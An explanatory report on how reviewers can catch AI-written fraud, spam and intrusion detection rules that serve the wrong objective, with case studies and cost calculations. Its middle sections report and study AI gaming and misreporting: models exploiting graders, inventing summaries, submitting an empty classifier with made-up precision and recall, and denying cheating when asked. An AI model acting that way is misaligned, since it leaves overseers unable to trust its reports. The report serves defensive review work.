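# Reviewing detection rules written by AI: how to catch rules that serve the wrong objective

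## What an AI-written detection rule is and what approving one commits you to

A detection rule is a written condition that decides which events a computer system flags, blocks or lets through. Payment firms use such rules against fraud, mail providers against spam, and organisations of all kinds against network intruders. Specialists used to write most of them by hand, but AI systems now draft a growing share. A large language model reads a threat report or a record of past alerts and proposes a new rule or a change to an old one. In this report, such a system is a rule-writer, the person who approves, amends or rejects its proposal is the reviewer, and approval-stage review is every check anyone makes on a rule before it takes effect.

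A proposed rule can run without error and still serve the wrong objective, meaning that it advances a goal other than its owners'. For example, a rule-writer told to reduce false alarms can do so by flagging less of everything, including fraud. To judge how well a reviewer can catch this, you need to know what a rule consists of, what happens to a draft before review, and what happens after approval.

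### The parts of a rule

Payment rules are the easiest to read. Stripe's *Rules reference*, the manual for the payment company's fraud filter Radar, builds every rule from an action and a condition:

```
Block if :amount_in_usd: > 1000.00
```

The action is "Block". The condition compares an attribute of the payment (its amount in dollars) with a value. A Radar rule can also allow a payment, have the card issuer authenticate the buyer, or send the payment to review. When a payment is sent to review, Stripe charges the customer as usual but puts the payment in a queue for a person to look at.

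Spam filters often add up points instead of blocking outright. The documentation of the open-source filter SpamAssassin includes this rule:

```
header FROM_HAS_MIXED_NUMS From =~ /\d+[a-z]+\d+\S*@/i
```

The pattern between the slashes matches a sender's address that has digits, then letters, then more digits before the @ sign. A separate "describe" line explains the pattern in plain English. The action is a score that each matching rule adds to the message's total, and a high enough total marks the message as spam. The default score is 1.0, according to a guide from the technical publisher Packt, and a score of 0 switches the rule off without deleting any of its text.

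For network intrusion, Suricata's *Rules Format*, part of the manual for an open-source intrusion detector, divides a rule into action, header and options. Its example, in shortened form:

```
alert http $HOME_NET any -> $EXTERNAL_NET any (msg:"Rule in URI"; http.method; content:"GET"; http.uri; content:"rule"; sid:123;)
```

The action is "alert". The header restricts the rule to web traffic leaving the organisation's own network. Most of the options restrict it further, to ordinary page requests with the word "rule" somewhere in the address. The "msg" text is the description an analyst sees when the alert goes off.

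Descriptions deserve some suspicion because the software ignores them when it matches events, so one can be wrong for years without breaking anything. Some formats have room for more than a one-sentence description. Sigma, a widely used format for rules that search security logs, has a field for the false alarms the author expects. The security platform Wazuh reproduces a sample rule for database errors in which that field reads "Application bugs".

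An exception rule keeps the system from flagging certain events. In Sigma, an author writes one by subtracting events from a selection ("selection and not filter"). In Radar, an author writes an "allow" rule, which Radar checks before block and review rules. If a payment matches the allow rule, Radar skips the rest. Stripe gives the example of a rule that allows payments under $10, which lets every such payment through, whatever its risk level and wherever the card comes from. *Rules*, from the payment company PayMongo, describes an allow action that also lets a transaction proceed "even if other signals are elevated". An exception's effect therefore depends on all the rules it overrides, which don't appear in its text.

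### Counting mistakes

A false positive is a harmless event that the rules flag. A false negative is a harmful event that they fail to flag. Two ratios summarise how often each happens:

- Precision is the share of flagged events that are harmful.
- Recall is the share of harmful events that the rules flag.

Precision and recall trade off against each other. A firm that flags every payment has perfect recall, but its precision equals the base rate, the share of all events that are harmful. A firm that flags only the most blatant fraud has perfect precision but very low recall. So precision can rise while the rules catch less fraud, because dropping a weak rule removes more false alarms than true ones.

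When the base rate of harmful events is low, a rule that wrongly flags even a small share of harmless events produces far more false alarms than real detections.

### From draft to production

A draft rule usually passes through the same stages in any field. The rule-writer drafts it from an input such as a threat report, a malicious sample or a set of past alerts. Software checks the syntax, a person or a program tests the rule on events, a person approves it, and it goes into production. *From Texts to Rules* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the early stages in detail for SIGMERGE, a research system that turns threat reports into Sigma rules.

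In one example, SIGMERGE processes a report of intruders running a command to uninstall part of Windows Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. It extracts the command, matches the behaviour to an entry in MITRE ATT&CK (a public catalogue of attackers' methods), writes a description of the attack and drafts a rule with three conditions. The program must be PowerShell, the Windows command tool; the command must contain either of two instructions that remove a Windows feature; and it must mention Windows Defender. The report contained only one of the two instructions, and SIGMERGE added the other because it has the same effect. A converter then turns the rule into a search query for the software that collects logs for the security operations centre (SOC), the team that handles an organisation's security alerts.

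Cai and colleagues replayed the attacks from ten real reports to see whether the rules worked. All ten rules had valid syntax, and eight detected the attack. One of the other two failed because its conditions were too strict, and the other because the exploit depended on a particular environment. In a larger test, the generated rules missed 24 of 200 variants of the malicious commands (12%) and flagged 43 of 600 harmless commands (about 7%).

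Those rates give a precision of about 80% in the test, where one command in four was malicious. If only one command in a thousand were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 1.2%, or some 80 false alarms for every attack caught. The harmless commands in the test were deliberate lookalikes, so ordinary traffic would probably set off fewer false alarms than that, but the test doesn't show how many fewer. Cai and colleagues require a person to inspect every generated rule before deployment. The maintainers of the official Sigma collection have accepted four of the system's rules.

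*From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSigma, which does a similar job with more components. It fills gaps in a threat report from public databases, splits the attack into single steps, and looks for the closest existing rules among more than 3,600 in the Sigma collection to use as templates. One language model drafts the rule, and another scores the draft and returns it for correction, for at most five rounds. When AutoSigma used large commercial models, every rule it wrote from five reports on the hacking group APT41 was valid.

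Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues count a rule as valid if it compiles and its logic should detect at least one relevant malicious event. A rule that also flagged half of a company's harmless traffic could meet that standard. They leave tests on live alert streams to future work. AutoSigma can also give reviewers more rules to read. One version wrote 124 rules from the five reports, while ChatGPT without the added machinery wrote 31.

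A rule can also be sound in general but wrong for the organisation that runs it. In *Context-Aware SIEM Rule Generation with LLMs*, Schafhauzer, Kapelinski and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 a short profile of an imaginary university-like organisation and had it write local rules to add to Wazuh's standard ones. They then ran 1,000 real login events through Wazuh with and without the added rules and compared the severity ratings with human labels. With the AI's rules added, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 58.9%, and precision among events rated "high" fell from 92% to 20%. The profile listed geography as the strongest signal but also ranked real impact above failed attempts. Most of the model's rules for outside addresses assigned a high or critical severity whether or not the attempt succeeded. The study is small and used one model, but a syntax check would not find this kind of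 failure, because the rules loaded and ran.

Vendors of commercial products promise more, but the evidence is mostly their own word. *Prophet launches AI Detection Engineer for security teams* (Tarre, 2026) describes a product that Prophet Security released in July 2026. According to Prophet, it finds gaps in an organisation's coverage, writes new rules, adjusts existing ones that cause too many false alarms, and tests each recommendation on historical data before proposing it. Customers can start by approving every change and automate more later. The product keeps an audit trail and can roll changes back.

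Other vendors have their own approaches to human approval. Mitiga states that its system FORGE submits each rule as a proposed code change for a person to review and never deploys one by itself. Google Cloud advertises an agent that builds rules and validates them with synthetic events. In payments, *Use Lithic AI Assistant to Write Rules in Plain Language* (Jacobs and Mehta, 2026) promotes an assistant for customers of the card company Lithic. Stripe's *Reduce fraud without adding unnecessary friction at checkout* promotes one that writes allow, block or review rules from ordinary English. Sublime Security's ADÉ drafts rules for email.

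At least one operator has removed the person from the routine path. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*, an engineer's account of a telecom company's security platform, reports, based on internal figures, that AI agents wrote more than eighty rules for the company's 5G core network and cut the human work per rule from about three hours to fifteen minutes. CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026) describes what appears to be the same platform, at Orange, as still in development, with a rollout under way.

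On that platform, a rule that passes a coded policy goes live without a person reviewing it first, and one that fails goes to an analyst. The policy weighs, among other things, the share of customer traffic the rule could affect if it goes wrong and the agent's confidence in its own proposal. The agent that proposes the rule estimates both. People still audit samples of the rules, but they approve the policy in advance, not each rule.

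### Approving a rule is not like approving an action

A reviewer who approves an exception rule releases every later payment that matches it, until somebody withdraws the rule. Most of those payments do not exist yet, so the reviewer cannot inspect them. By contrast, an analyst who releases a single suspicious payment can see its amount, account and card, and a mistake affects only that payment.

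The consequences also take time to appear. Cardholders often dispute a fraudulent charge weeks after it went through, so the newest data shows less fraud than actually occurred. Before a merchant adds or updates a rule, Stripe searches the merchant's past payments for matches and sorts them into groups. The "succeeded" group contains payments that nobody has refunded or identified as fraud yet, and some of these are frauds that nobody has reported. A reviewer who approves a rule based on that group is relying on classifications that can still change.

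Overly broad exceptions are also hard to notice, which is probably the most important difficulty with exceptions when a rule may serve the wrong objective. A firm usually learns within days that a blocking rule is too broad, because honest customers complain. But the harmful events that an exception lets through produce no alert, so no analyst opens a case and no label enters the records from which the next rule-writer will learn. A disputed charge may eventually expose a payment fraud, but a network intruder may not leave even that much evidence.

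In its guidance on allow rules, Stripe acknowledges that a merchant cannot know which of its past blocked payments would have been fraudulent. The test of a proposed rule does count "overrides", the payments that Radar blocked but the rule would allow, and Stripe treats a large number of them as a warning.

Rollback offers limited protection. It restores the old rule but doesn't recover money lost while the new one was in force, and someone must notice a problem before rolling back.

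### A payments case

A hypothetical payments firm handles 1,000,000 payments a month, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, a base rate of 0.2%. Its rules flag 10,000 of these payments, including 1,200 of the fraudulent ones. The other 8,800 flagged payments are from honest customers, and the staff who check flagged payments cannot keep up. The firm asks its AI rule-writer to reduce false alarms.

The rule-writer proposes one exception, to stop flagging payments under $50 from accounts more than a year old. It attaches the results of a backtest, in which it ran the changed rules on a month of past payments.

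| | Current rules | With the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Payments flagged | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Frauds caught | 1,200 | 1,140 |
| Frauds missed | 800 | 860 |
| Harmless payments flagged | 8,800 | 5,860 |
| Precision | 12% | 16.3% |
| Recall | 60% | 57% |

On these figures, the proposal does what the firm asked. False alarms fall by a third, and the rules still catch 95% of the frauds they caught before, though they miss 60 more in the month that the backtest covers. The condition takes a few seconds to read, and its logic is plausible, since small purchases by long-standing customers seem unlikely to be fraudulent.

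## How a proposed rule comes to serve the wrong objective

A proposal like the payments firm's exception for small purchases can come to serve the wrong objective by four routes:

- The stated measure omits something that matters. The firm mentioned false alarms but not missed fraud, so a rule-writer that follows the request to the letter may let more fraud through.
- The rule-writer has learned what reviewers approve. If the firm's reviewers usually accept exceptions and send back new blocking rules, it will tend to propose exceptions.
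- The training of the underlying model rewarded high scores over the real task. Such a model may do whatever makes the backtest come out well, even if the firm's request was complete.
- Someone has manipulated the rule-writer's inputs.

The exception could be worded identically in all four cases, so a reviewer can't tell from the text which one applies. The remedies differ, though. Rewriting the request helps if the request was incomplete, but does much less if the model habitually takes shortcuts.

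### A score with no term for missed attacks

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the real goal. The number of false alarms is a poor proxy by itself, because switching off every rule would reduce it to zero. No reviewer would approve that, but it is harder to notice when a rule reduces false alarms by missing some attacks. The results for ADÉ, Sublime Security's rule-writer for email, in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) include several examples.

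ADÉ starts from one malicious email. It examines the message, looks up existing rules for similar threats, drafts a rule, tests it on the original message and past mail, and revises it. A person then reviews the result, much as an engineer reviews a colleague's code.

To compare ADÉ with human authors, Bertiger and colleagues took rules that Sublime's experts had written and removed them from ADÉ's knowledge base one at a time. Each time, they gave ADÉ a malicious email that the missing rule would have caught and had it write a new rule. They then ran both rules on about 45,000 emails that Sublime had received for analysis over 14 days, and labelled the relevant emails by hand as malicious or benign.

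They scored each rule with this formula:

Score = ½ × (malicious emails flagged ÷ all emails flagged + unique malicious emails flagged ÷ all emails flagged)

The first fraction is the rule's precision. A "unique" email in the second is one that no other rule in Sublime's set finds. These were the results for fake voicemail messages, a common lure for stealing passwords.

| | Human rule | ADÉ's rule |
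|---|---|---|
| Emails flagged | 344 | 6 |
| Malicious | 304 | 6 |
| Harmless | 40 | 0 |
| Malicious and unique | 264 | 5 |
| Precision | 304 ÷ 344 = 0.884 | 6 ÷ 6 = 1.000 |
| Unique share | 264 ÷ 344 = 0.767 | 5 ÷ 6 = 0.833 |
| Score | 0.826 | 0.917 |

ADÉ's rule caught about 2% as many malicious emails as the human rule but scored higher. Both fractions in the score are divided by the number of emails the rule flags, so missing malicious emails doesn't lower the score. A rule that flags only one of 45,000 emails gets a perfect score if that email is malicious and no other rule finds it.

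ADÉ scored higher than the human rule in five of the eleven cases with published results, and in all five it caught fewer malicious emails. The closest case is phishing through Microsoft Dynamics 365 forms. Neither rule had a false positive, and each caught 24 emails that no other rule caught. The human rule caught 57 emails in total and ADÉ's caught 56. ADÉ's rule scored slightly higher (0.714 against 0.711) because it caught one fewer of the emails that other rules also caught.

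The rules for messages impersonating the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase showed the opposite pattern. ADÉ's rule caught 116 malicious emails, compared with 33 for the human rule, and had 75 unique catches, compared with 31. But it also flagged 16 harmless emails, while the human rule flagged 2, and it scored lower (0.723 against 0.914). Many organisations would accept 14 more false alarms in two weeks to stop 83 more phishing emails.

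Across all eleven rules, ADÉ's versions caught 740 malicious emails and the human-written versions caught 3,345, at almost equal precision (97.9% and 98.1%). These totals are rough because an email that matches two rules may count twice. One human-written rule, for business email fraud with a mismatched reply address, accounts for nearly half of the human total. Without that rule and its ADÉ counterpart, the human-written rules still caught more than twice as many emails (1,788 against 705). The study lists at least 18 rules as tested, so these eleven may not be typical.

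Bertiger and colleagues call the comparison "somewhat apples to oranges" because ADÉ had a single email to work from, while the human rule-writers set out to catch a broad behaviour and had a large collection of messages to learn from. The totals are therefore not a fair measure of AI rule-writers, since ADÉ might well write broader rules if it had more examples. The score is still flawed, however, because it would have ranked the rule with six catches above the rule with 304 whoever had written them.

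The researchers also had reasons for choosing this score. They could not calculate true recall because nobody knows how many malicious emails got past all the rules, and they included unique catches to credit rules that add to what the whole set finds. They published the raw counts next to the scores and concluded from them that ADÉ's rules find less. The two groups of rules scored about the same on a separate measure of brittleness.

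In *More than plausible nonsense*, Sublime's own article about the study, Filar and Bertiger (2025) present the same result favorably. They acknowledge that the human rules generally had higher recall, but they describe ADÉ's rules as "more surgical" and treat near-perfect precision as a strength of the AI. They also list net-new coverage, the additional share of a known attack campaign that Sublime catches with the new rule running. This measure would make up for part of what the score leaves out, but the study's accuracy tables don't include it.

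The choice of measure affects the rules as well as the report on them. While ADÉ drafts a rule, other AI components analyse the test results and report on true positives, false positives and robustness, and ADÉ revises the rule until the results are acceptable. This feedback would reveal a draft that flags 40 harmless emails, but it might not reveal one that misses 298 malicious emails, because ADÉ has no list of the emails its rule ought to catch.

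### Michigan's search for benefit fraud

A measure can also omit the harm to people whom a rule wrongly flags. Michigan made this mistake with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which processed unemployment claims and was not a language model. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of an appeals court ruling, describes MiDAS as software in which the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had programmed "logic trees" to help process cases and identify fraud.

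The agency had strong reasons to look for fraud. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The state's auditor had also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency hired contractors to build a system that would verify eligibility and catch potential fraud.

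The most detailed account of how MiDAS worked comes from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a lawsuit by five people the system had accused. The court was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so it took its facts from their complaint without testing them at trial.

According to the complaint, MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and flagged any discrepancy. Claimants reported their income by the week, but MiDAS spread a worker's total wages for a quarter evenly over every week in it. Suppose a worker earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income for the other nine weeks. MiDAS would assign $400 to every week and flag those nine weeks for undeclared earnings.

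The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire and, if the claimant did not answer within ten days, found deliberate fraud by default. Some questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using, and others were never sent. In effect, MiDAS treated a discrepancy and no reply as proof of intent to deceive.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, as Michigan Public reported in *State review* (2016). A state review of some of these cases (22,427, according to the complaint) found that the system had been wrong 93% of the time, which means its precision was about 7%.

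The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reviewed a later batch of 14,454 cases and reversed 47.5% of them, a lower rate than in the earlier batch but still a high one. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had come from averaging wages over a quarter, so that one formula produced about 4,900 of the false findings in the batch.

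The agency gained from these errors. Kohl, a law professor who had represented some of the accused, reports in the case study *Automated Stategraft* that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million within about a year of the launch. According to the complaint, the agency's contingency fund grew by about $152 million over a longer period, from late 2012 to October 2016.

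Kohl puts the number of claimants wrongly accused of fraud at 40,000. Anyone with a fraud finding had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times the amount, with interest, so a person who had received $10,000 could owe more than $50,000. The state took money from wages and tax refunds to collect these debts. One of the five plaintiffs was evicted from her home, and another filed for bankruptcy.

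The plaintiffs alleged that officials knew the findings were false and pursued the money anyway. The case is instructive even if they are wrong about that. Michigan built MiDAS after complaints about overlooked overpayments and uncollected penalties, and the system looked like a success by both measures because every finding brought in money or the prospect of it, whether or not the claimant had done anything wrong. According to Kohl, the vendor maintained that the system was working as the state intended.

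Honest claimants protested, as a payment firm's customers would. But according to the complaint, the agency left well over 90% of calls about appeals unanswered, and many people didn't learn of the accusation until after the deadline to appeal. The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Michigan later reduced the penalty to 100% and banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies found by a computer.

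### Learning what reviewers approve

Human reviewers also rely on proxies, and they tend to choose ones that affect their own workload. For *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 professionals at nine organisations who write or change rules for detecting network intruders. When describing how they judge a rule's performance, all 17 mentioned the number of alerts it triggers, 16 mentioned false positives, and only three mentioned false negatives as a main concern.

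One of the three worked in incident response, dealing with intrusions after they happen, and did not consider false positives especially bad. This person was willing to accept a 50% false positive rate in a rule for a sufficiently dangerous threat. Most of the others ran or staffed security operations centres, where each alert creates work.

Their concern about alert volume is reasonable. At one company, a supplier's new rule raised an alert whenever a computer used an outdated file-sharing protocol, which many of the company's clients still used legitimately. One interviewee said "it broke everything". A flood of alerts can bring down the database behind the monitoring system, and then nobody sees any alerts. The interviewees also considered missed attacks. Fifteen of them mentioned coverage of threats as a way to judge a whole rule set, but they seldom applied the idea to a single rule.

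Testing a single rule for missed attacks is difficult because the attack may never occur during the test. An analyst at the same company said the team instead runs a new rule on the traffic of several of its biggest customers. If the rule raises no alerts, the team considers it "probably well written" and puts it into production, even though a broken rule can also raise no alerts.

An AI system that learned from decisions like these would probably learn to write rules that raise few alerts. This is an inference, because Vermeer and colleagues studied people and did not train an AI. For example, an AI might write three drafts of a rule for a rare attack that does not occur during the test. The first would detect the attack and flag nothing else. The second would also detect it but would flag 30 harmless events. The third contains a misspelt file name, so it can never match anything.

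The first and third drafts both produce no alerts in testing, so a reviewer who relies on the test results approves both and sends the second back for changes. If approval is the training reward, the third draft, which matches almost nothing, earns full reward, while the second, which works but is noisy, earns less. The first and third drafts earn the same reward, but a rule that matches almost nothing is much easier to write than one that is both general and precise.

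The people who approve rules could correct this later if they learned about missed attacks. Vermeer and colleagues found almost no such feedback. SOCs revised their rules after large numbers of false alarms, but had little experience learning from attacks they had missed.

A rule-writing system can also pick up reviewers' preferences without retraining. ADÉ's designers chose not to fine-tune their own model, but ADÉ consults existing rules before it drafts a new one. If approved rules go into the library that such a system consults, each new draft starts from what past reviewers liked. Reviewers' preferences could shape explanations too. Bertiger and colleagues noticed that ADÉ writes many more helpful comments than most human authors do. If such comments also make approval more likely, a system that learns from approvals will write reassuring ones whether or not they are accurate.

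There is some direct evidence that models adjust to what they believe a grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models on documents describing a grader. Some documents said the grader preferred one way of writing a short Python program, and others said it preferred the alternative. Ordinary models changed their style only slightly. Models previously trained to exploit graders changed it more, even though the documents never mentioned the exploits those models had learned.

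*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a related test of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. When what human users wanted conflicted with what the grading algorithm rewarded, o3 favoured the algorithm, and did so increasingly as training progressed. A reviewer who approves or rejects rules is also a grader, so a rule-writer might adapt to the reviewer's habits in the same way. Neither experiment involved detection rules, though.

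### Training that rewards the score

A model may already tend to exploit graders before any organisation asks it for a rule. Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader (often a program) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When an attempt scores well because of a gap in the grader, training makes the exploit more likely too. Researchers call exploiting a grader in this way reward hacking or specification gaming.

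The model need not intend this. Rogero recalls a study of models that had learned to recognise pneumonia in chest scans. They relied partly on identifying which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more pneumonia cases, and they performed much worse on unfamiliar scans.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight test settings, five of them without coding, to find out how training affects this behaviour. In one coding setting, a model has to complete a set of written tasks, but the file for one task is empty. The model has information showing that the grader checks only loosely for an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading program and invented a summary of an article that did not exist. In another setting, a model acting as a sales agent can reach its quota only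 by recording sales that don't qualify.

The researchers compared four pairs of openly available models, each pair showing the same model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited the grader more often, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 43% in non-coding settings and 301% in coding ones. Writing detection rules is more like the coding tasks, because software can check the output automatically. Telling models not to exploit a particular feature of the task, or letting them withdraw from the task, substantially reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

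*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks that offered both an honest solution and possible shortcuts. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without the usual preliminary stages. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but was then trained mainly on worked examples, had a rate of 0.6%. All of their later training differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, but it fits the results from the four pairs.

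One of Thaman's cases closely resembles what a reviewer of detection rules faces. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was asked to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, and to report its precision and recall. It read the script that would check its submission and found that the script never loaded the classifier. It then reported made-up but plausible figures and submitted an empty file as the classifier. The submission passed every automated check.

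The reviewer at the payments firm also has a table of precision and recall produced by the system under review. If the rule-writer ran the backtest itself and could edit the output, the table is part of the proposal and not independent evidence for it. Thaman also found that simple changes to the test environment, such as removing access to the grader's files, cut exploit rates by 88% in relative terms without reducing the models' success at the tasks. The risk from this route therefore depends partly on what operators let the rule-writer read and change.

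A training setup built for detection rules could also have gaps. *CTI-REALM*, by Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, presents a Microsoft benchmark in which AI agents read threat reports and write rules to detect simulated attacks on Linux machines and cloud systems. The researchers know which attacks took place, so they can count the attacks a rule misses, which Sublime could not do. But suppose a developer trained a model on such a benchmark and all the simulated attacks came from one test machine. A rule that matched the machine's name would score as well as one that matched the attack, but it would catch nothing in a customer's network.

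The problem persists in better models. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so they could pass only by cheating, and found that stronger models generally cheated more. Rogero's survey reports that later studies had mixed results on this. Training a model to have good character may not be enough either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave an open model from OpenAI several stages of such training and then rewarded it in coding environments that it could exploit, and the character training did not prevent reward hacking.

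The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking ability, which included 2026 models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis attempted to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable. When the institute asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious, their answers did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. So if a reviewer asks an AI whether it took any shortcuts in writing a rule, a "no" is weak evidence that it didn't.

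## Stating the rule's purpose and costs, then reading the rule against them

Before opening a proposal, the reviewer should write down what the rule is for. A usable statement covers the harm to stop, the cases the rules must catch, the cases they must leave alone, and the cost of each kind of mistake. Take the payments firm whose rule-writer wants to stop flagging payments under $50 from accounts more than a year old. Its statement might read:

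- Harm to stop: losses from people who pay with cards or accounts that aren't theirs, including what they take later with the same card.
- Must catch: small payments that test whether a stolen card works, any use of a card reported stolen, and purchases by someone who has taken over a customer's account.
- Must spare: routine small purchases that customers make with their usual card.
- Costs: $4 of staff time to check a flagged payment, and for each missed fraud, the payment itself plus any later losses.

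The firm originally asked for fewer false alarms. In this statement, false alarms are a cost to weigh against others, and reducing them is no longer the goal.

Stating the purpose and costs first matters because a proposed rule comes with the rule-writer's own test, a backtest table showing flags, frauds caught, precision and recall. A reviewer who starts with that table will ask whether the numbers look good and probably won't ask about a loss the table omits. Reviewers who set the costs afterwards can also pick figures that suit a verdict they have already reached, perhaps without noticing.

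This is an argument, not an experimental finding. The closest evidence is about people who write rules. For *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked three professionals how they begin a network detection rule, before running a larger study of AI-written rules. All three start by working out what an attacker could reach and exactly what the rule should detect. Someone reviewing a finished draft can easily skip that step.

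One statement of purpose can cover every rule aimed at the same harm. Reviewers don't have time to write one for each rule, since a system like AutoSigma can turn a few threat reports into more than a hundred rules. If a reviewer learns from a proposal about a legitimate case that the statement left out, they should amend the statement and record the date and the reason, so that others can see that the standard changed while a proposal was waiting.

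### Working out the costs

Suppose the frauds that the exception lets through average $40 each. In the month that the backtest covers, the exception removes 3,000 flags and misses 60 more frauds:

- Saved on checks: 3,000 × $4 = $12,000
- Lost to fraud: 60 × $40 = $2,400
- Net gain: $9,600

Thieves often make a small purchase to check that a stolen card works before they spend more. If all 60 missed frauds are tests of this kind, and each leads to a further $300 loss, the firm loses another $18,000. The exception then costs the firm a net $8,400 a month. The rule and the backtest are the same in both calculations, so the verdict on the exception depends on whether anyone recorded the $300 loss.

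A reviewer who doesn't know the average later loss from each missed fraud can still work out that the exception breaks even at $160. The average would be $160 if, for example, 32 of the 60 frauds were tests that each led to $300 in losses and the other 28 led to nothing. Deciding whether the true average is above or below $160 is easier than estimating it exactly.

Banks have used cost models that leave out the later losses. In the late 1990s, Stolfo, Fan and colleagues built fraud detectors from half a million card transactions at each of two American banks, Chase and First Union (*Cost-based Modeling for Fraud and Intrusion Detection*). They agreed a cost model with a bank representative. A missed fraud cost the amount of the transaction, so a thief's one-dollar test charge counted as a one-dollar loss. Each investigation cost a fixed sum, and the model automatically approved any transaction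 smaller than that sum, however suspicious it looked, because investigating it would cost more than it could save.

The model was still better than simply counting errors. On the Chase data, a combination of 50 detectors classified 89.6% of transactions correctly and saved $818,000. The best single detector was slightly less accurate, at 88.8%, but saved $840,000. A reviewer who compared only accuracy would have picked the combination, even though it saved less.

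Later researchers disagreed about what a missed fraud costs. In *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods*, Wickramanayake, Kapugama Geeganage and colleagues (2020) found six projects that used the transaction's value and four that used the card's available credit. They warn that a system based only on transaction value may miss the early test payments on a stolen card. Using the available credit avoids this by assuming that a thief can spend all of it before the cardholder notices, which will often be too pessimistic. With $2,000 of credit on each card, the 60 missed frauds would cost $120,000, and hardly any exception for small payments could be justified.

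Data from the card network Visa (2025) suggest that later losses are a real concern. Criminals use software to test large numbers of card details, a practice called enumeration. Accounts hit by enumeration had 22 times the fraud rate of other accounts. Of those that later had fraud, 33% had the first case within five days of the approved test. These figures don't give a loss per test, and they cover one kind of attack, so they can't confirm the $300.

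The firm could make its own estimate by taking last year's confirmed small frauds and adding up the fraud on the same cards over the next 90 days, but its records would miss whatever the thieves spent elsewhere. The statement of purpose should therefore specify whose losses count, including those of people wrongly flagged, whom Michigan's measures of benefit fraud left out.

The cost estimate also needs a date, because one that was right in 2024 might now be too high. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) reports that losses from enumeration were 16% lower in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier, while Visa was blocking more of these attacks.

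So far the calculation also counts only staff time as the cost of a false alarm. *FraudFox* (2026), which describes a method for choosing which orders to investigate, adds a cost for "friction" to honest customers. This might be the price of a coupon or the business the firm loses if the customer buys less in future. Of the 3,000 flags the exception removes, 2,940 are on honest customers' payments. At $3 of friction each, removing them saves another $8,820.

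| Costs counted | Monthly effect of the exception |
|---|---|
| $4 per check and $40 per missed fraud | Gain of $9,600 |
| Also $300 of later losses per missed fraud | Loss of $8,400 |
| Also $3 of friction per honest customer flagged | Gain of $420 |

If nobody can justify the $300 or the $3, the reviewer doesn't yet know whether the exception is worthwhile. The reviewer could reasonably send the exception back and ask for a narrower version that keeps most of the saving and releases fewer test payments.

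Sometimes the costs show that the firm is checking the wrong thing. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) tests fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, and its median payment is $0.007. A $1 human check would cost 143 times that. In the test, running the detector cost $138 to protect $18 of payments, and even at ten cents a check it cost more than it protected. When payments are this small, it makes sense for a person to review an agent once enough evidence has built up, but not to review each payment. The payments firm could do something similar. A single $45 payment may not justify a $4 check, but five in an hour on a newly added card probably would.

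In network security, the damage from a missed attack is harder to price. Stolfo and colleagues proposed a cost that depends on the type of attack and the service it hits, but left open how an organisation should set it. A rough ratio can still help. Checking an alert is worthwhile if the chance that it is real, multiplied by the damage the check would prevent, exceeds the cost of the check. The lowest acceptable precision is therefore:

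Minimum precision = cost of a check ÷ damage prevented

If a check costs $30 and catching the intrusion prevents $30,000 of damage, a rule breaks even when only one alert in 1,000 is real. A rule for a minor nuisance might need a precision of 50%. The formula assumes analysts have time for the extra checks. If they don't, each new alert takes time from another one, and a check effectively costs more than $30.

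### Comparing the condition with the statement

The reviewer can now open the proposal. They should read the rule's condition before its description and state in plain words what the condition matches. They then compare that statement with the description, and then with the lists of cases to catch and to spare.

The exception for small payments conflicts in several ways with the list of cases that the rules must catch. The $50 limit applies to each payment, so a thief could make ten payments of $45. The age condition applies to the account and not to the card, so the exception would cover a stolen card added yesterday to an old account, or an old account that a thief took over this morning. The words "stop flagging" are unqualified, so the exception may also override a rule for cards reported stolen. A better draft might also require the card to have been on the account for a year, limit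 the number of payments per day, and leave the stolen-card rule in force.

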